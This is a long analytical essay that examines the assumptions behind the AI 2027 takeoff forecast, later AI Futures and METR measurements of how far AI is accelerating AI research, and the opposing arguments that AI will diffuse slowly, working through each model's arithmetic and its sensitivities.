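| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting fewer experiments on bugs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Copies of one AI sharing the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

Together these gave 5.8, with a 90 per cent range of 3.4 to 10, and they settled on 5.

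For the superhuman AI researcher, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses the same approach with a longer list, including better research taste. This gives a progress multiplier of 417, with a range of 130 to 1,900. The forecast sets this estimate aside because it "feels too high" and uses two other methods.

In the second method's hypothetical, the company's own staff work 30 times faster with the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their work would go with a tenth of their computing power, and the median was 60 per cent of normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power. They then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the computing power and got 22 per cent, which means that work at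 30 times the speed would produce about seven times the progress. Their formula actually gives 26 per cent, or nearly eight times the progress. Without the reduction to 40 per cent, it would have given about 14 times.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast also used a Twitter poll with 185 responses, by far its largest sample. But the poll asked how much faster research would go with ten times *more* computing power, so the forecast used it only to judge how far to adjust the smaller poll's results.

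The AI 2027 takeoff forecast multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, an estimate that came from brainstorming. It multiplied again by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the best researcher. Its authors had asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and the forecast used the square root of that. Finally, it roughly halved the total to 26, on a "wild" guess, because copies of one AI lack the diversity of a human team.

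**Interviews.** The third method relied on Forethought, whose interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a very similar scenario in March 2024. Each employee had 30 AI copies that worked 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. The answers about the overall pace of AI progress varied widely:

| Researcher | Normal progress | Time needed with the AI copies | Speed-up |
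|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the geometric mean, 5. They doubled it because algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress, then multiplied by the same factor of 2.5 for skill. The result was 24 after rounding.

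With only five people, one answer can change the result a lot. Without the third researcher, the mean would be 3.5 and the final multiplier about 17. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks and thought the group best represented researchers who expect relatively quick progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, and chose 25. The agreement is some evidence for that figure, but both estimates use the same factor of 2.5, which came from eight friends. If the friends overrated their best colleagues, both estimates are too high. The 90 per cent ranges are also wide, from 8 to 139 for the first estimate and 5 to 112 for the second.

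The last two multipliers build on this one. The eight friends had also estimated that better research taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as one of median researchers. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25, rounded the result to 10 and multiplied it by 25 to get 250. For superintelligence, they estimated a further speedup of about 18 times, lowered it to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, and multiplied 250 by 8 to get 2,000.

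Any error in the estimate of 25 therefore carries through to everything after it. If the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier were 8 and the later ones fell in proportion, the formula would give a takeoff of about two years. The takeoff would last less than four months at 139 and about ten weeks at 417. Rejecting 417 made the forecast takeoff roughly four times as long.

The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 may also be too high. When the interviewed researchers estimated the separate effects of having AI copies, such as fewer bugs, the product of their answers averaged 14, almost three times their direct estimate of 5. People seem to overstate a total when they build it up from parts, and the superhuman coder's multiplier was estimated only this way. If it were overstated to the same degree, the correct figure would be about 2, and the first gap would take almost nine months instead of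 about five.

### Where the human-only times came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first gap by considering four cases. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the gap is zero, and a 25 per cent chance that the missing skills would need only new training environments, which human engineers could build in about two years. They gave a 30 per cent chance that training those skills would also take much more computing power, so that people would first have to find more efficient algorithms, and a 30 per cent chance of a scientific obstacle, such as the AI needing too much data to learn. They guessed about five years for each of these last two cases. For comparison, they estimated that game-playing AI took about a decade to get from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero.

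The AI 2027 takeoff forecast calculates the second human-only time from two more guesses. It assumes that the field would have done ten years' worth of research by the time an AI matched the company's median researcher, and that humans would need another five years to build one that matched the best. Those five years raise the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The forecast treats the step to a superintelligent researcher as twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to 33.75. The second human-only time is the difference, about 19 years.

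The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that the last step is 1.5 times the size of the previous one. The medians alone give 80 years, while the forecast's simulation produced a median of 95 years.

These calculations magnify any error in the guess of five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried ten years, which implied returns to research close to those in an earlier takeoff model by Tom Davidson. The second gap then requires 60 years of research instead of 19, and by the same steps the third would require 560. If the multipliers stayed the same, the takeoff would last about two years and three months.

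Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times are probably the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. A researcher can compare this month's work with last month's, but nobody has spent decades trying to improve a superhuman AI without its help. The AI Futures Project later called its estimate of the returns to research crude. Its newer model calculates these returns differently and predicts a slower median takeoff.

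### How wide the forecast is

The published ranges are much wider than a single date suggests. All of them assume a superhuman coder in March 2027.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
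| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The forecast therefore gives a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within about three months, and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 70 years. The slow end comes partly from the assumption that the company never gets more chips, although a real company would build more data centres over several decades. The human-only time for the last gap ranges from 2.4 years to a million years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the upper end is probably too high.

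In another respect the ranges are too narrow, because the simulation uses a single value for each multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the forecast's limitations, which they attribute to a lack of time. The published ranges therefore leave out the difference between two years and four months that comes from uncertainty about one multiplier. Their later warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition applies at least as much to these fixed values as to the human-only times.

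FutureSearch's professional forecasters used the same framework and gave longer estimates. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the first gap, compared with 0.3 in the AI 2027 forecast. For the second gap, three of them gave a median of one year, more than three times the AI 2027 estimate.

The FutureSearch forecasters expected the second gap to need less research than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with a median human-only time of 11.5 years rather than 19. Dividing each side's human-only time by its calendar time gives an average speed-up of roughly 12 for FutureSearch and over 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. These ratios of medians are only approximate, but they suggest that the two sides disagreed about how much AI would help. FutureSearch also thought a very long delay less likely, with an upper estimate of 2.1 years for the second gap.

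These answers may not apply if the superhuman coder arrives later. Lifland tells AXRP that an early arrival would suggest that each advance needs relatively little computing power and research, so the rest of the takeoff would probably be quick too. Kokotajlo is less sure, and suggests in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update that a later takeoff could be extremely fast because companies would have built up vast amounts of computing power by then.

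### Which parts are assigned

Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned the starting date, the 30s in the definitions, the fixed supply of chips, the superhuman coder's multiplier, the first human-only time and the guesses that produced the two later ones. The multiplier of 25 is partly an empirical estimate because it draws on researchers' answers, but Kokotajlo and Lifland chose how to adjust and combine those answers. They calculated the later human-only times, the calendar times and the ranges from these inputs. They also partly calculated the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, and made a large adjustment to the 2,000 by judgement.

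The calculation shows how moderate-looking assumptions can produce a very fast takeoff. A fivefold speed-up, a few years of remaining research and a multiplier that keeps rising together imply a takeoff of about a year, though someone who accepts these assumptions may not realise it. But the same formula gives five years if AI's help levels off once it matches the best human researchers. Choosing between these results requires evidence about AI research from outside the formula.

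The team assigned the pace of the story's takeoff more directly. AI 2027's *Research* page presents the takeoff forecast as an argument that a takeoff of about a year is plausible. Lifland tells AXRP that the forecast influenced where the milestones fell relative to each other, but that making the story's takeoff twice as fast or slow would have been a lot of work, so the team changed little. The team kept revising the forecast after fixing the story's dates, and left a four-month gap between the forecast's date for superintelligence and the story's. That suggests they did not tune the numbers to match the story exactly. Even so, the story's dates might have stayed the same if the forecast had given a median of three years.

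## Models that calculate the speed-up, and attempts to measure it

The multipliers in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast apply to AIs that nobody has built yet, so most of them are guesses. Other models try to calculate the speed-up from assumptions about how research works. Researchers have also begun to measure how much AI already helps programmers and AI companies. In November 2026 one of these measurements was so high that the AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week.

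### Automating research task by task

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, divide research on software and chips into many tasks. As AI improves, it takes over more of these tasks, which adds to the total research effort and speeds up the next improvement. Both models measure capability in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power counts as much as doubling the number of chips.

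The pace depends heavily on how much effective compute must grow to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks to AI that can do them all. Suppose this gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing the gap then takes four years, or two if AI's help raises average growth to 100-fold a year. If the modeller had chosen a 100-fold gap, the same growth rates would give two years and one year.

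With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model for this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. Both models base their estimates of the effective compute AGI needs on comparisons with the human brain, and neither is presented as a good description of what happens after AI automates all AI research.

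### When progress accelerates by itself

Whether that last stage turns into an explosion depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software gives a company more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research than the one before.

Let *S* be software efficiency and *E* the total research effort so far. If each doubling of *E* yields *r* doublings of *S*, then *S* is proportional to *E* to the power *r*. Suppose that AIs do all the research, that the company gets no more chips, and that software twice as efficient lets it run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of *S* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers share the work. So:

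**time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)**

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before and 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort and twice as long. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
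| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| All of the first ten | 20 months | 5 years | over 500 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A company would see the same first six months on either side of the line, so it couldn't tell which side it was on from early progress alone.

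This version ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips makes research only 1.41 times as fast. With *r* at 2, that speed-up exactly cancels the extra effort each doubling needs, so every doubling takes six months. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. If experiments were the only limit, extra AI researchers would add nothing, and each doubling would take longer than the last whatever the value of *r*.

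Two things can loosen the bottleneck. A company can buy more chips, and AIs can learn to choose experiments that teach them more.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 includes both. It calculates progress in three stages:

1. **Coding.** The model estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the original version, the forecasters extended METR's trend in the length of task that AI can complete, and chose a length at which they thought coding would be fully automatic. They adjusted the trend for AI's own contribution to research and for slower growth in chips and staff.
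2. **Research taste.** Chips still limit how many experiments the company can run, so the time until AI can match the best human researcher depends on how good the AI already is at choosing experiments, and on how quickly it improves.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AIs do all the research. Better taste produces better software, which produces AIs with better taste.

Three parameters mainly determine whether the last loop accelerates without more chips or better coding: how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than typical ones do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, which the team calls a taste-only singularity.

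With Lifland's median settings, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In the older AI 2027 takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the tenth would end after about 13 years in the newer model and 19 months in the older one. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the team based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

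The settings are uncertain, so the simulations vary widely. In 38 per cent of them, successive doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast. Extra chips and better coding also shorten many of the other takeoffs. Overall, Lifland's version gave a 26 per cent chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43 per cent chance within three years. In the median simulation, the gap was about five years.

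Lifland then raised these chances by hand to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. The correction is reasonable, but it shifts the median from about five years to under three, so Lifland assigned much of the final pace himself rather than calculating it with the model.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The first stage kept a disputed assumption from the older model that the team used to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive in *AI 2027*. In one version of that model, each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete took 10 per cent less time than the one before. In a 2025 critique, the blogger titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of what AI can do today.

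The arithmetic supports the objection. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take 40.5, so AI can handle tasks of any length after 45 months. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks would reach one-month tasks in 24 months, and one that starts with one-second tasks would reach them in 39. With a constant doubling time, these would take 33 and 86 months. Starting with tasks 3,600 times shorter therefore delays reaching one-month tasks by only 15 months, instead of 53.

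The team replies that AIs will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, at which point the measure must become infinite. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it does not show that the bend has begun or that 10 per cent is the right amount, and the date depends on both.

The forecasts depend heavily on whether the curve bends upwards. With median settings, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the bend and in September 2028 without it. In the newer model, removing the bend delayed Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Still without the bend, a doubling time of four months, which better matched the most recent data, brought the date forward to 2030.

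Two of the older model's faults also made its forecast earlier. It unintentionally assumed that software research would not get harder, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before it could automate coding. Correcting the estimates of this early help added about two years to the forecast.

### New dates for the automated coder

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that task lengths were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the task length that would correspond to automated coding from three years to one.

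Because that second change was a judgement about what the measurement meant, the team relied less on task length in August. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which it preferred, on how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts moved slightly earlier. From then on, the team's dates assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could and that governments wouldn't slow them down.

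A simple version of the speed-up method uses three numbers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the AI Futures Project assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the level of an automated coder. The amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

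| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |

The full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more tasks, so it gives earlier dates. One reader quoted its result for Kokotajlo, with the speed-up included, as a median of October 2027 and an 80 per cent range from November 2026 to May 2031.

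Another reader questioned whether any speed-up shows that a company could dismiss its programmers. A programmer who works 20 times as fast may still be doing something that the AI cannot. The reply in the AI Futures Project's comments was that AIs will take over coding gradually, so the speed-up shows how close they are to doing all of it. That is plausible for most of the work but less convincing for the last few tasks, which could keep people employed long after they have stopped writing code.

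### How much AI helps today

The current speed-up alone can move the simple forecast by two and a half years, but it is hard to measure. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

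A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, since developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Both studies used AIs that are now well out of date, but the gap between the believed and measured speed-up in the first trial is a reason to be careful with surveys.

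AI companies often rely on surveys. Staff at Anthropic reported a typical speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. The AI Futures Project argues that even if staff exaggerate, the increase is real unless the exaggeration has grown too. But the two surveys aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it was weak evidence, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

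Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output may not have risen as much, because coding is only part of the job and AI-written code may be longer or worse. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from standard economic models that a researcher's total output would have more than doubled if the code were as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

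METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the horizon's original doubling time as four months, which is eightfold growth a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

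The time horizon measures how long a task an AI can handle, not how much time it saves a company, so an AI that can handle tasks eight times as long does not make research eight times as fast. AI is also weaker at work that nobody can check automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing a useful test takes some of the same judgement as choosing a good experiment, and skill at choosing experiments determines whether the AI Futures Model produces an explosion.

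### From faster tasks to faster progress

Speeding up a programmer's task speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because the gain shrinks at each step between them. Suppose that AI makes coding four times as fast and that coding is half of a researcher's work. The other half takes as long as before, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast overall. If labour and experiments matter equally, software improves 1.26 times as fast, and this figure is the progress multiplier. If software accounts for half of AI progress, AI as a whole improves 1.13 times as fast. With instant coding, that last figure would be 1.21.

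By the same reasoning, a measured doubling of overall progress is much more striking, and METR reported one in November. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth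 in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders cannot check that last figure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's own estimate was close to that figure, however. Its public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

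Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result. If overall progress has doubled while computing power grows at its old rate, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimated that the labour speed-up needed today is about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

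The match is less impressive than it looks. The square comes from assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for 70 per cent, a threefold improvement in software would need a labour speed-up of about five. The staff's figure of 12 is also self-reported, and METR's first trial gave reason to doubt such reports.

### The forecast after METR's report

Five days after the assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That would put research speed five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the team's August grading had placed it well behind. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

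All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Such an AI could also do the coding, so this implies an automated coder by then too. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
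|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

These results all depend heavily on data from one company, so they don't independently confirm one another. The earliest date also comes from the part of the model that its authors had considered least likely. If the model missed November's speed-up because its structure is wrong, the few simulations that matched may be a poor guide to what follows. Adding a second condition, that AI's effect was only 1.2-fold in May, moved the earliest date later. The team investigated why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

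*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson took METR's report as strong evidence for earlier automation, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. AI had become better at research than Davidson had realised, and was improving faster. A doubling of progress without faster growth in chips rules out the view that chips strictly limit research today, but chips could still become the limit later.

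Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. If half of that progress comes from software, software would have to improve five times as fast to triple the overall pace. At that constant speed, the takeoff in the AI 2027 forecast would last 24 years, or less if companies kept adding chips.

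## Adoption lags in accounts of slow diffusion

Even if AI research doubles or triples in speed, hospitals and factories may take decades to make full use of the results. In accounts of slow diffusion, the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide use, sets the pace of events. Someone has to choose the length of that lag, as with the progress multiplier in a takeoff forecast.

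### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because faster invention does little to speed up the three other stages they describe: building products, learning to use them, and reorganising firms and rewriting laws. Suppose invention takes five years and these stages take three, five and 15 years, for a total of 28 years. If AI made invention ten times as fast, the whole process would still take 23.5 years.

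Safety is one reason for the delay. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a health software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

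Organisations cause delays too. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it on the job, one firm at a time. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the pace depends on how long each wave of deployment takes. If a product needs ten waves, it will take 20 years at two years per wave, or five years at six months per wave. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons why a wave takes time, but those reasons don't determine how long it takes.

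More capable AI might also shorten the later stages. An AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would need less special software and less retraining of the people around it. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements for workers. Whether they are right matters a lot, because halving the last three stages in the example would save 11.5 years, while the tenfold speed-up in invention saves only 4.5.

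Their policy advice also depends on the lag. They argue that American controls on chip exports will do little good because a lead of a few months hardly matters in "a game of decades". A six-month lead is 2.5 per cent of a 20-year process. If the process took three years, the same lead would be about 17 per cent of it, and the controls would look more useful.

### What the historical lags measure

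The best-known analogy is electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their factories around production lines. They also had to reorganise the work, give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them.

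If AI adoption took forty years, as electricity's did, it would last until 2062, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If it took a third as long, it would last until 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast neither date, and David's explanation for the delay applies to AI better than his forty-year figure does. An insurer can use AI without rebuilding its offices, but it still has to decide who approves a claim and who is liable for a mistake.

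Electricity might be an unusual case, but studies of many technologies also find long lags. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added more recent digital and energy technologies. It found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries, and also that lags had declined.

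Countries also catch up with one another faster than they used to. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that gaps between countries in their use of a technology shrink by about 4 per cent a year, which halves them in 17 years. For technologies developed since 1925, the rate was three times as high as for older ones.

Applying the 45-year average to AI would be a mistake, though. The average measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, across rich and poor countries and inventions from very different periods. A chatbot can arrive almost everywhere on the day its developer puts it online, so AI's lag by this measure is close to zero. That figure is little help in estimating how long an American insurer will take to reorganise around AI.

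Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, measured when a technology arrives in a country separately from how intensively the country then uses it. Poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that access is a poor guide to use. But the comparison is between countries, and the gap between two firms in the same city could close much faster.

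Critics also question whether AI belongs with these technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. Both sides expect a gradual start, so seeing one would not show which side is right.

### Acemoglu's ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned slow diffusion into a number. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. The calculation is:

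**productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

Acemoglu took the inputs from other people's research. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, one study estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and another that using AI would pay for itself in 23 per cent of those. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of the economy, so Acemoglu's total of 0.66 per cent implies an average cost saving of about 14 per cent on those tasks. The table shows what happens if these inputs change.

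| Assumption | Tasks exposed to AI | Share of those where AI pays | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% |
| AI pays in every exposed task | 20% | 100% | 14% | 2.9% |
| AI can help with three times as many tasks | 60% | 23% | 14% | 2.0% |
| Both changes | 60% | 100% | 14% | 8.6% |
| Both changes, and the saving doubles | 60% | 100% | 29% | 17% |

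The last row is 26 times Acemoglu's figure, but it would add only about 1.6 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, which has averaged about 2 per cent since 1947 according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Even if AI did every task in the economy at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 100 per cent, or about 7 per cent a year, so no choice of inputs can produce an intelligence explosion. Economists use this formula for small changes, and it would be unreliable long before the gain reached 100 per cent.

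The main reason is that the list of tasks is fixed. The exposure estimate comes from a 2023 study, and AI can now do much longer and harder tasks than it could then. The calculation also leaves out AI that improves AI research, which would keep adding tasks to the list and lowering the cost of each. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but excludes the most important ones. That objection is fair if people use the estimate to argue against a fast takeoff. The estimate is much harder to fault as a measure of what firms would save by using 2023 AI on existing work, and Acemoglu argues that even 0.66 per cent may be too high.

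Estimates also depend on the definition of exposure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with its own inputs, and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Lowering the threshold to 40 per cent would increase the share of the economy counted as exposed, even with no change in AI.

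The annual pace depends on the ten-year window, because time does not appear in the formula. The same 0.66 per cent works out at 0.13 per cent a year if firms adopt AI within five years, and 0.03 per cent a year if they take 20. The window also affects which tasks are worth automating, because AI may get cheaper during the decade. According to MIT Sloan, the costs of using AI may exceed the benefits in the other three-quarters of exposed tasks. If those costs fell quickly, the second row of the table could become more realistic than the first well before the ten years were up. Like an end-year snapshot, a ten-year total does not show whether the gains came steadily or all at the end.

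### First use and deep use

AI use looks very different depending on what surveys count. Narayanan contrasts two findings from one study, that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 and that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate in effect assumes that AI makes people 25 per cent more productive while they use it.

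A single survey cannot show how fast AI use is growing. If the share of work hours involving AI use doubled every year from August 2024, it would reach half between mid-2028 and early 2031. If it doubled every three years, it would reach half between 2036 and 2044. Both projections start from the same data, but the first would fit *AI 2027* fairly well and the second would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

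The figures from 2025 mostly show how far deeper use of AI lagged behind first use. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. It also cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

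Some lags can disappear quickly, however. The newsletter reports that use of ChatGPT's little-used "thinking" models rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a switch that chose the model automatically. Companies can remove some obstacles by changing the product so that users don't have to change their habits, but this doesn't remove others, such as a hospital's liability for a wrong diagnosis.

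Anthropic's revenue showed that businesses were paying for AI on a large scale by 2026. Firms that keep paying have probably moved beyond trials, but revenue doesn't show how many have reorganised their work or how much of the spending comes from a few heavy users, such as software companies.

The wider economy showed little sign of upheaval. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the journalist Derek Thompson that average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 per cent and rising employment in seemingly vulnerable jobs were what one would expect of a normal technology. They may be right, but these statistics are a weak test. If AI assisted 0.5 per cent of work hours in August 2024 and that share doubled every year, it would have raised productivity by only about 0.4 per cent by May 2026, which few people would notice in GDP figures. If the share had started at 3.5 per cent, the gain would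 be about 3 per cent, which would be easier to notice.

### Adoption inside an AI laboratory

Takeoff may depend most on how quickly a few AI companies adopt their own products. In Cotra and Narayanan's published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra worried that companies would use AI almost exclusively for AI research, so that most of its effects on the outside world would come late and suddenly. She distinguished between the first place where AI has explosive consequences and the last job that it replaces. The most cautious adopters, such as those in medicine and law, determine when the last job is replaced, but they have no such influence over the first explosive consequences.

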